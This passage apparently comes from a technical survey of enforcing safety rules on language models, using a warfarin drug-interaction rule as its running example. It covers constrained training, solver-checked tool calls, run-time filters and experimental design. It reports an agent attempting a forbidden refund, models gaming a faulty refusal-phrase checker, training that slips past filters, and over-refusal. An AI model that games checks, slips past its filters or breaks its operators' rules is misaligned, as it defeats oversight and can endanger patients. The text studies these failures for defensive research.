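Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted risk of passing a model that is over the limit. For example, with 400 answers, a standard deviation of 4, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.28 × 4 / 20, or about 0.26. A model with an average cost of −0.5 would pass, and one with an average of −0.2 would fail. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep using the earlier model. Training uses a similar margin to make a pass more likely.

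The guarantee comes from the final test, so a developer could apply the same test to a model trained in any other way. The guarantee weakens if the developer keeps testing new models until one passes. If five models in a row are just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even with new test prompts each time.

In 30 trials with Qwen2 1.5B, a small open model, every model passed and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of prompts. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, but only narrowly, since 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with five increasingly strict limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though there was only one run for each limit.

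The larger problem is that the limit has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels, and comparisons only determine differences between costs. If someone added 5 to the cost of every answer, the cost model would fit the comparisons equally well, but a language model that had met a limit of 0 might now exceed it. Zero therefore does not separate safe answers from harmful ones, and passing the test with high confidence does not show that a language model is safe. Safety labels, or a checker that counts violations, would fix this.

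### Constrained training without a reward model

Preference optimisation can also account for harm. The simplest version, SafeDPO, swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs ordinary DPO. A logical checker could label the answers as safe or unsafe without any change to the training program.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keep an explicit multiplier. They first run DPO on the helpfulness rankings, which produces a helpful model π_r. They then train the final model π on the harmlessness rankings. The formula for the best policy lets them express the cost of an answer through the probabilities of these two models, so they don't need a separate cost model. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, the loss is

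−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log(π_r(y₁|x) / π(y₁|x)) − log(π_r(y₂|x) / π(y₂|x)) ] ).

It falls when the final model reduces the probability of the harmful answer by a larger factor than that of the safer one. If the true costs differ by 1, the bracket settles at λ/β. For λ = 3 and β = 1, the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of e³, or about 20, as they do between the first two columns of the sore-knee table.

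In the full algorithm, people repeatedly judge new answers, and the program uses their judgements to update λ. Collecting these judgements is expensive, so Du and colleagues tested two cheaper versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other uses Safe RLHF's cost model to update it. On the test set from the Safe RLHF project, both versions did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, both did better than all the other methods. However, Safe RLHF's reward and cost models produced the scores on both sets, so the TruthfulQA result doesn't show whether the answers were true.

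Du and colleagues also prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost can become arbitrarily small with enough data and enough rounds. But their bound on these errors grows with the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible answers. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, so no real data set could make the bound small. The proof also applies to a model picked at random from all the rounds, whereas developers normally release the model from the last round.

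### Keeping the multiplier stable

Releasing the last model is risky if training has not settled. While harm is over the limit, λ rises and the model becomes more cautious. By the time harm falls below the limit, λ may be far too high, so the model keeps becoming more cautious while λ slowly falls. Later λ is too low, and harm rises again. The average over many rounds may be fine even though the last model is too harmful or too cautious.

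Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with two numbers that start near their balance point at zero. Each step adds α times the second number to the first and subtracts α times the first from the second. This multiplies their distance from the balance point by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards. With α = 0.6, the distance more than quadruples in ten steps.

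The remedy is to take the cost's trend into account when updating λ. If g is the latest excess over the limit and g_prev the one before it, the program uses 2g − g_prev instead of g. If the excess has just fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the update uses 0.1, so λ stops rising sooner. Li and colleagues prove that with this correction the last policy approaches the best one at a steady rate, if training can set every probability freely. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy gets within some distance of the best one, which depends on the errors in each update.

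They tested the method on Alpaca 7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The corrected multiplier led to a higher reward and better safety scores than the ordinary one. But they chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. Their step size for λ was 0.5, more than 12 times the largest in Safe RLHF. The experiment shows that the correction can stabilise training, but not that the instability is serious at normal settings.

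Every guarantee concerns a cost that someone has already defined or learned:

| Method | What the researchers prove | What the proof assumes about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Nothing about the trained model | No proof, but the method treats zero as the boundary of harm |
| CS-RLHF | The best policy exceeds the average limit by at most ε | The classifier's score is the harm to be limited |
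| HC-RLHF | A model that passes is over the limit with probability at most δ | The learned cost is the harm to be limited, test answers are independent, their average is normally distributed, and users' prompts resemble the test prompts |
| Primal-dual DPO | Excess cost shrinks with more data and rounds | A true, bounded cost exists, people's judgements follow it in a known way, and some policy stays strictly below the limit |
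| Corrected multiplier | The last policy approaches the best one | The learned costs are bounded, and some policy stays strictly below the limit |

The last assumption in the table rules out absolute bans on breaking a logical rule. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, no policy can have an average cost below zero, so the last two proofs do not cover a limit of exactly zero. They do cover a limit of 1%.

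### Using a checker's verdict as the cost

All five methods learn their cost from human judgements, not from checking a logical formula. In ordinary conversation, OpenAI's rule-based rewards come closest to doing so, but their weights are fixed and the training has no explicit limit on harm. These studies therefore leave the combination untested for open conversation. The PPO version of constrained training could easily accommodate it, because PPO only needs a number for each finished answer, and a formula checker can supply one.

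For the warfarin rule, the program would have the model write the next answer in recorded conversations where a user has mentioned the drug. The cost V would be 1 if that answer recommends ibuprofen and 0 otherwise. The average of V is the violation rate among the patients the rule protects, so very safe answers cannot offset a violation and unrelated prompts cannot dilute the rate.

A verdict of 0 or 1 also makes the release test simpler. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative to the t-test that doesn't assume a normal distribution but does need costs within known bounds. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 0.1, its upper bound is the observed violation rate plus 1.7 percentage points. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives a much tighter bound, about 0.06% if the checker finds no violations in the 4,000 answers. A program can check that many answers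 quickly, but pharmacists would need weeks.

However, the bound applies to the checker's verdicts, and errors in those verdicts can distort training. If a checker catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, it will flag 2.9% of all answers when the true violation rate is 1%. The model could not meet a 1% limit by obeying the rule, because the checker would flag 2% of its answers even if all of them were acceptable. The multiplier would keep rising until the model found answers that the checker never flags, and refusals are the easiest to find. Setting the limit at 2.9% would correct for this at first, but the checker's error rates may change as the model's answers change.

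Rare violations also make the multiplier noisy. At a true violation rate of 1%, a batch of 128 answers contains no violation about 28% of the time, so λ would often fall when it should stay constant. A long moving average reduces the noise but delays λ's response, which makes oscillation more likely.

A learned cost C and a checker's penalty V could be combined in the reward R − λ₁C − λ₂V, with a separate limit and multiplier for each kind of harm. The method of Li, Ju and Shroff already allows several constraints. C would give a graded score for the many harms that nobody has written as rules, while V would enforce the few rules that a program can check. If both terms penalised the same answers, C would also provide a useful signal in batches where V is zero for every answer.

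Preference optimisation is less suited to an explicit multiplier. Du and colleagues' loss assumes that people sometimes prefer the more harmful answer, and it estimates the difference in harm from how often they do. A checker always selects the answer that obeys the rule, which implies an infinite difference. Training would then keep widening the gap between the two answers whatever the value of λ, unless the developer stopped early or added some random disagreement to the labels.

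### The price of a constraint

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for the KL term during reinforcement learning. Each of these four models had about 7 billion parameters in the Safe RLHF paper. The reward model, cost model and frozen copy only score answers during this stage, and together they take up about 42 GB at two bytes per parameter. Training the language model takes much more memory. PPO adds at least one more network, the critic, which estimates how good an unfinished answer is. Chittepu and colleagues avoided the critic by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their scores.

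Du and colleagues train two models instead of three. With a fixed λ, their method ran on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory, which they report is too small for Safe RLHF. The version that updates λ needed four such GPUs, but for less than an hour. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the Safe RLHF procedure to models that also take images. It still alternates between updating the model and the multiplier, so it keeps the separate reward and cost models.

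Replacing the learned cost model with a checker would save about 14 GB if the checker consists of fixed text matchers, like SpecGuard. If the checker uses a language model to ground its propositions, most of the saving disappears, and a rule with several propositions may need several model calls per answer.

Human judgement is the other large expense. Dai and colleagues employed 70 annotators, selected from about 200 candidates, and collected new rankings in each of the three rounds. A checker could take over the repeated labelling for the rules it covers, but people would still have to judge helpfulness.

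## Enforcing the rule while the model generates

Constrained training might reduce violations of the warfarin rule to 1% or even 0.1% of answers, but a patient could still receive one of those answers. A check during generation examines each answer and blocks every violation it detects, however likely the model was to write it. The model must then generate an acceptable alternative.

### Masking tokens

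At each step, constrained decoding masks forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. An automaton reads the text so far and determines which tokens could still lead to a permitted text. Developers use this method to make models write valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.

The same method can ban a word. A model may write "ibuprofen" as several tokens, so the automaton has to track how much of the word the model has written. It should also look ahead, or the model could get stuck after "ibup", where almost no other word is possible. Anand and colleagues deal with a similar problem when they mask the names of forbidden tools. The names "book_flight" and "book_train" both start with "book_", so their program masks a shared token only if every tool it could lead to is forbidden.

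Masking also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a model answers a question about a sore knee with "Take" 90% of the time and "Rest your knee" 10% of the time. After "Take", it writes "ibuprofen" in 99% of cases and "naproxen" in 1%. The table compares two ways of banning the word "ibuprofen":

| Answer | No ban | Masking | Discarding the answer and trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take ibuprofen | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
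| Take naproxen | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Rest your knee | 10% | 10% | 92% |

The mask takes effect only after the model has written "Take", so all the probability of ibuprofen passes to naproxen. Naproxen is a similar painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, so the mask has made a rare dangerous answer the usual one. Discarding complete answers that break the rule and sampling again preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, as an exact shield does, but the model would need about nine attempts on average.

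The developer could add naproxen to the banned words, but the mask would still block "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", which may be the most useful sentence for this patient. Token lists match spelling, and nobody has an automaton that accepts exactly the sentences that recommend a drug.

### Checking tool calls with a solver

Logical rules are much easier to apply to tool calls than to prose. If a pharmacy assistant orders drugs through structured commands, a program can read the patient's name and the drug's name exactly and look up the patient's prescriptions in a database. The program can also finish checking a command before it takes effect, because other software has to carry it out.

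Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such commands. One of its rules for an online shop is that the assistant must identify a customer before it opens an order, and that the order must belong to that customer. In first-order logic, which can refer to particular objects and moments, the rule is roughly

∀t ∀o [ open(o, t) → ∃t′ < t : identified(owner(o), t′) ].

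Developers write rules in a small language with terms such as "Before" and "After", and Agent-C translates them into logic. One rule is that, for every time t and order o, if the assistant opens o at t, it must have identified the owner of o at an earlier time t′.

When the model proposes a tool call, the check runs as follows:

1. Agent-C reads the name of the tool and its arguments.
2. It gets any other facts it needs, such as who owns the order, through functions that can read the shop's data but not change it.
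3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a program that solves logical formulas.
4. Z3 searches for a continuation of the record that satisfies every rule. If it finds one, the call goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C records an error so that the model can take it into account at the next step.

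With an open model, Agent-C can delete just the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers do not reveal all the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C must resend the whole prompt to their models. For Qwen3 8B on the shop's tasks, deleting only the call reduced the discarded text from 257 to 18 tokens per step and raised task success from 36.5% to 42.1%.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfied the rules before a call, it still does after Agent-C allows the call. The proof assumes that the written rules are correct and that no other process changes the shop's data in the meantime. It covers only tool calls, so the assistant could still give dangerous advice in a message.

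The grounding problem returns with rules that depend on something found only in the conversation, such as the shop's requirement that the customer agree before certain changes. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool that the model calls to record the customer's agreement. If the model calls it without asking the customer, the record still satisfies the formula.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 ordinary tasks for the shop and 50 for an airline. They also wrote 34 hostile tasks in which the user tries to get something the rules forbid. Across all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% without Agent-C and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both followed them in 100%. The results for the ordinary tasks alone were:

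| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | Completed the task within the rules, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
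| Qwen3 32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The hostile tasks account for much of the gap in the overall figures. Without Agent-C, Claude followed the rules in only four of the 17 hostile shop tasks and completed the forbidden action in five. In one test, a user demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and Claude tried to comply although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

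The theorem predicts the perfect scores if the same rules are used for both enforcement and scoring, so the gains in task success are more informative. Those gains partly reflect the definition of success, because a run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. An agent can therefore improve by completing the same tasks without breaking rules. The two commercial models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance, but there is no sign that enforcement made these agents less useful.

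The check also takes time. With Qwen3 32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without Agent-C.

### Telling the agent what to do instead

An agent told only that a call is forbidden may keep repeating it. Anand and colleagues found that in one airline task, DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as its judge, blocked 50 calls in a row because they lacked a user confirmation that the manual did not require for this task. The agent never made the booking. In another task, a rule-based guard correctly refused business-class tickets in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and five runs ended with no flight booked.

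Their own system, MENTOR, returns the relevant sentence of the manual and an allowed call. It finds that call by solving a game between the agent and its environment in advance, much as a conventional shield does. The solution identifies which calls would break a rule and which would bring the agent closer to finishing its duties. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR returns the exact command for the distance check. If only an argument is wrong, the solver looks for a permitted value. MENTOR also prevents the agent from stopping while a duty remains, although in the main tests it stops enforcing this after 25 calls. The guarantee that the agent will finish its duties is therefore weaker than the ban on forbidden calls.

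For open models, MENTOR can also change the token probabilities. It masks forbidden tool names and raises the probability of useful ones, increasing it further each time the agent ignores them. The program masks each argument separately, so two permitted values can still form a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. This is a sensible measure for a safety rule, since an agent that follows it on four days out of five is not reliable. The table shows the results for two commercial models:

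| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Shop | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every figure rose, though each set has only 43 to 57 tasks and the standard errors are about seven points. On a separate set of banking tasks, MENTOR's text advice raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 0% to 76%.

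The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in five runs sometimes fell, for example from 95% to 86% for GPT-5.4 mini on the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. Some of this may be chance, but a mistake in the shield would also have this effect, because a wrong formula can block the right solution in every run, whereas a model's errors vary from run to run.

Grounding made a much larger difference. MENTOR uses a language model to turn the task description and any free-text tool results into labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, Qwen3 8B succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With the same formulas and agent but Qwen3 8B as its own labeller, that fell to 5%. On the shop tasks, however, the choice of labeller hardly mattered. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 labeller, trained on GPT-4.1's labels from other tasks, reached 68% on Sneaky Sasquatch, so the labeller can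 be small if developers train it for the job.

The delay MENTOR adds depends on the agent. On the Operations tasks, a tool call by Qwen3 8B took about ten seconds with or without MENTOR. For Llama 3.1 8B, the time per call rose from 0.6 to 2.3 seconds when MENTOR changed its token probabilities. Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task.

MENTOR does not check what the agent writes to people, and Anand and colleagues say it is unsuitable for settings where the agent has to talk to people.

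### A safety budget for free text

For prose, researchers have replaced the formula with a learned cost. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to stay within the cost limit, but settled for limiting the average cost. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, return to the stricter goal without retraining the model. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and tracks how much is left.

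If z is the remaining budget, d the budget at the start and c the cost of the next piece of text, then

z₀ = d and z_next = (z − c) / γ.

With the discount factor γ set to 1, each sentence's cost is subtracted from the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the first two sentences cost 0 and 6, which leaves 4. A third sentence that costs 5 would exceed the budget, while one that costs 1 would leave 3. The remaining budget is part of the state, so the policy can depend on how much the answer has already used.

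An answer that exhausts its budget gets an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues prove that if some policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, because any chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. For a rule such as the one about warfarin, a checker could count each violation as 1 and the developer could set the budget at 0.5, so that a single violation would exhaust it. No finite Lagrange multiplier can provide such an absolute ban.

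The proof applies to the best policy, but InferenceGuard only searches for good answers. It has the model write several short continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats this until the answer is complete. A critic, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, predicts whether each unfinished answer will end within its budget and how helpful it will be. If every continuation looks unsafe, InferenceGuard blocks the tokens used in the failed attempts so the next attempts differ. The search can still run out of attempts before it finds a safe answer.

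In tests on prompts from the Safe RLHF project, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget when the underlying model was Alpaca 7B, which has had no safety training. All answers stayed within it when the model was Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-trained model from the same project. With Alpaca, the search fell short of the theorem on about 9% of answers.

In both the theorem and the results, an answer is "safe" if Dai and colleagues' cost model gives it a total cost of at most 10. InferenceGuard used the same model to guide the search and to score the finished answers, so the test could not reveal harm the model misses. The proof also requires that costs never be negative, because harmless sentences could otherwise add to the remaining budget. Dai and colleagues trained their model to give safe answers negative scores, so those scores would need adjusting before the proof applied. Ji and colleagues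 left jailbreaks to future work.

Their comparison also shows that a per-token method can stay safe but become useless. ARGS, which chooses each token by its expected reward and cost, often stayed within the limit by writing very short answers.

### Choosing among finished answers

A simpler method for free text is Best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, which scores each answer as r − λc, the same combination of reward r and cost c as in constrained training, but finds the weight λ without changing the language model.

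It starts by having the model write several answers to a small set of prompts. It then uses the formula for the best policy under a KL term to reweight these answers and estimate the average cost for any λ. Raising λ never raises that average, so the program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search range. In the earlier sore-knee example, with a limit of 1%, λ = 3 leaves 15% of answers unsafe and λ = 8 leaves 0.1%. The program would next try 5.5, which leaves 1.5%, and would soon settle near 5.9.

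According to the paper, this weight solves the constrained problem for methods that choose among complete answers. For Best-of-N this is only approximately true. If half of the model's answers recommend ibuprofen and the program chooses among eight with λ = 5.9, it picks an unsafe one only when all eight are unsafe, which happens 0.4% of the time rather than 1%. The approximation worked well in the experiments, since smaller weights exceeded the limit and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

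The researchers tested LARA with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B and compared it with methods that retrain the model. For Llama, separate reward and cost models scored the answers to 1,024 prompts. Best-of-N with LARA's weight was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, changing λ made almost no difference to Best-of-N. The researchers suggest that this judge mixes the two qualities, because its scores for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. It is also possible that the penalty mostly removed answers that only the cost models rated as harmful. Human ratings would help to decide between these explanations.

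LARA's weight also works with methods that score one token at a time, but the paper makes no exact claim for them. The learned models scored ARGS and similar methods as less helpful than the plain instruction-tuned model. One reason is that ARGS scores the beginnings of answers with a reward model trained only on complete answers.

### Checking text as it appears

The program can check the answer one sentence or claim at a time, since a single token is too short to judge and waiting for the complete answer delays the reader. It holds back each finished sentence, runs the checker, and either releases the sentence or deletes it and has the model write another. C-SafeGen applies certified checks to streaming text in this way.

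Rewriting only the flagged sentences takes less work than restarting the whole answer. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 2% of acceptable sentences, and its errors are independent. About 18% of acceptable ten-sentence answers would then contain at least one flagged sentence. If the model finished each draft before it was checked and started over whenever a sentence was flagged, it would write about 22% more text. If it rewrote only the flagged sentences, it would write about 2% more.

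The checker needs the earlier text and the patient's messages as well as the current sentence, because "Take one of these every six hours" is harmless or dangerous depending on which drug the previous sentence named. The program also cannot take back a sentence it has released. If the first sentence recommends "the usual painkiller" and the third identifies it as ibuprofen, the program has already released the recommendation by the time the third sentence is checked.

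A certificate for free text can only be statistical, because no proof covers the step from words to labels. A developer could run a release test like the one for constrained training on the complete system, including its checker, but people would have to count the remaining violations. The resulting bound would not cover someone trying to defeat the checker, because their prompts would not resemble those in the test.

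### Training a model to work with its filter

Training and checking can be combined, and the simplest way is to check the answers of a model that already has safety training. Suppose a checker catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. The table applies it to two models that answer warfarin patients who want pain relief:

| Model | Violations written | Violations that reach patients | Answers blocked |
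|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 78% | 3.9% | 74.5% |
| With safety training | 1% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The checker blocks most of the untrained model's answers, and nearly 4% of patients still receive dangerous advice. Training makes both rates small. InferenceGuard's results also suggest that training helps, since its success rate was higher on the safety-trained Beaver model than on Alpaca. But Dai and colleagues' cost model both guided Beaver's training and scored its answers, which gave Beaver an advantage.

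This example assumes that the checker still catches 95% of violations after training, which may not be true if the developer trains the model with the same checker. In the worst case, training removes only the violations that the checker can detect and leaves the others as common as before. The trained model would then recommend ibuprofen to 3.9% of patients, and the checker would catch none of these answers. The combination would block far fewer answers than checking alone but would be no safer. A developer can reduce this risk by using different checkers for training and generation, ideally with different sources of error.

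Training a model only to get past its filter causes another problem. Suppose the filter gives each answer a harm score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.5. An answer that scores 0.49 then earns the same reward as one that scores 0.05, so the reward does not push the model away from the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. If the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer whose correct score is 0.49 has a 46% chance of being blocked, compared with about 0.1% for one whose correct score is 0.2. Similarly, a harmful answer whose correct score is 0.51 has a 46% chance of getting through.

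Boundary Guidance, a method from October 2025, trains the model to avoid answers in this uncertain region near its filter's threshold. For the warfarin rule, this would favour "Use an ice pack" over "Some people find anti-inflammatories helpful", which a filter could reasonably score either way. Training has to combine the reward for distance from the threshold with a reward for good answers, so that the model gains nothing by being clearly harmful.

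### Trained and enforced rules compared

The choice between training and enforcement involves four practical differences:

| | Training alone | Enforcement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At best a statistical limit on how often violations occur | Blocks every violation the checker detects; researchers can prove this for tool calls | The same block, and fewer undetected violations if training reduces those too |
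| Delay | None | From milliseconds for text matching to several drafts for Best-of-N | Usually less than enforcement alone, because fewer answers need another draft |
| Over-refusal | Caution can spread to harmless requests | Depends on the checker's false alarms and on what follows a block | Both causes remain, but the model triggers fewer blocks |
| Changing a rule | New training data and another round of training | A new formula, table entry or penalty weight | An immediate change to the check, then retraining |

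Whether enforcement or training works better depends on the kind of rule. Enforcement has a clear advantage for exact rules about actions. Despite extensive training and having the rules in their instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke at least one rule in almost 30% of ordinary airline tasks. For harm in free text, training did better in the LARA experiments. Best-of-N can only choose among the answers the model writes, while training can teach it to write better ones.

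Over-refusal depends as much on what happens after a block as on the checker's accuracy. A program that replaces each blocked answer with an apology turns every false alarm into a refusal. If the model writes another draft instead, a false alarm only delays the answer, provided the checker accepts the new draft. Releasing a flagged answer after the last attempt, as the self-correcting clinical pipeline did, removes the guarantee. For a rule about dangerous drug combinations, a better last resort would be a fixed message approved by a pharmacist, such as advice to ask a doctor before taking any painkiller.

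The difference in effort is greatest when a rule changes suddenly. A clinic that uses both methods can immediately add a new drug interaction to the checker's table, then later retrain the model to suggest a safer drug in its first draft.

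## Testing whether the combination makes deployed models safer and more accurate

A clinic that trains its model on the warfarin rule and also checks every answer would want to know whether it needs both and whether its patients still get accurate advice. To find out, researchers would need to switch the training and the checking on and off separately.

### The design

Every version should start from the same instruction-tuned model and use the same prompts. The experiment then varies three things:

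- **Safety signal.** In half the training runs, people decide which answers are harmful. In the other half, the checker judges the same answers.
- **Optimisation.** Half the runs subtract a fixed penalty for harm. The other half set a limit on harm and adjust a Lagrange multiplier.
- **Enforcement.** The researchers test each finished model with and without a checker at run time.

The first two choices produce four trained models, and testing each one with and without enforcement gives eight systems. The starting model, also tested both ways, is the baseline.

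| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| People's labels against the checker's, with the same optimisation | Whether written rules give a better signal |
| Fixed penalty against a limit, with the same labels | Whether the constraint helps |
| The same model with and without the run-time check | What enforcement adds to training |
| The starting model and a trained model, both with the check | What training adds to enforcement |

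A comparison of training methods can easily change two things at once by accident. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained one model by instruction tuning and another by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, and reinforcement learning gave better results. But the first model imitated answers derived from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, while the second learned from a reward model's scores. The training signal and the method both changed, so we can't tell from the result which mattered.

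In the constrained runs, the limits for the two signals have to correspond to the same true violation rate. An average learned cost of zero and a checker's violation rate of 1% are different targets. Pharmacists could label a few thousand answers beforehand so that the researchers can match the limits. For a fair comparison, the fixed-penalty method also needs as many trial runs to tune its weight as the constrained method gets to tune its settings.

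Training methods that use the same prompts can need different amounts of compute. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own refusals to harmful prompts, filtered its answers with Llama Guard 3 and trained it on those that passed. For the smallest model this took 3.05 hours, compared with 21.3 hours for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. A fair comparison would count the time spent writing answers, running the checker and searching for settings.

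The model being trained should generate its own training answers. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size. The whole experiment also needs repeating on a second base model, because in Jia and colleagues' tests the same instruction tuning raised one model's safety score by 0.39 and another's by only 0.02.

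*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) offers a useful small-scale template. Its model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, and a faulty checker looks only at the last pair. Every method starts from the same checkpoint and runs with five random seeds. Of the 1,024 tasks, 608 are for training, 208 for calibration and 208 for testing. The experiment scores true correctness separately from the checker's reward. However, because training and testing use the same tables, it tests only new combinations of familiar rules.

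### Why the interaction matters

Suppose the four trained models, without enforcement, have these made-up violation rates:

| | Fixed penalty | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels | 4% | 3% |
| Checker's labels | 3% | 1% |

The limit lowers the violation rate by 1 point with people's labels and by 2 points with the checker's. The 1-point difference between these effects is the interaction. If the two effects only added up, the combined model would have a 2% rate. A researcher who tested only the first and last models would see violations fall from 4% to 1% but could not tell whether the combination was responsible.

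The interaction could also have the opposite effect, because a rising multiplier might push the model to exploit a faulty checker more than a mild fixed penalty would.

One experiment shows how much interactions can vary. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined two optimisers, GRPO and GSPO, with three penalty settings, on the same base model and prompts. Each task came in several versions. Some were multiple-choice questions that a program could mark. Others were open-ended questions, often with jailbreak wording, that a language model had to judge.

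AIR adds a penalty when the average reward on an open-ended version of a task differs from the average on the checkable versions. It treats the checkable average as fixed, so training can't close the gap by making the model worse at the checkable versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the model answered every version correctly. The interaction is AIR's gain under GSPO minus its gain under GRPO.

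| Test | GRPO | GRPO + AIR | GSPO | GSPO + AIR | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar kinds of prompt | 71.2 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 98.1 | +14.4 |
| Safety, new kinds of prompt | 13.7 | 60.8 | 16.7 | 63.7 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics, new kinds of prompt | 40.7 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 51.3 | −23.9 |

AIR helped equally under both optimisers on new safety prompts. In mathematics, it improved accuracy under GRPO but slightly reduced it under GSPO, so a test with GRPO alone would have been misleading. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had about 100 tasks, so the standard errors of these interactions would be roughly seven to nine points, before counting variation between training runs. The first interaction could therefore be chance, and the third needs repeating.

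The safety gains are encouraging for the warfarin rule because they suggest that training on versions of a task that a program can check can improve behaviour on versions it can't. Wang and colleagues also replaced the judge for open-ended prompts with a simple search for refusal phrases. The model trained with GRPO alone soon earned nearly full reward but did badly according to a stricter judge. With AIR, the model also learned to earn the reward but behaved much better according to the stricter judge.

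### What to measure

The main measure should be the violation rate among patients the rule protects, as judged by pharmacists who don't know which system wrote each answer. None of the general safety tests below covers the warfarin rule, so the researchers would have to write those conversations themselves. The other measures can partly rely on existing tests:

| Measure | Existing tests | Known fault |
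|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | HarmBench, StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak, SORRY-Bench, AILuminate | Scores depend on the judge, and some models score close to the maximum on StrongREJECT before any extra training |
| Over-refusal | XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, and many models already answer nearly all of them |
| Knowledge and reasoning | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME | Short questions with one right answer do not test medical advice, and the AIME 2024 set, which combines that year's two exams, has only 30 problems |
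| Rules not trained on | Drug pairs and rules kept out of training | Many studies change only the prompts |
| Durability | All the other tests, repeated after harmless tuning | The result depends on the data used for the later tuning |

The choice of judge can affect the measured rate of harmful answers more than the choice of training method. Using Llama Guard 3, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 43% of WildJailbreak prompts before any extra safety training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 73% in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, using Qwen3-Guard and counting answers it labelled "controversial" as harmful. Differences in prompts and settings may explain part of the gap.

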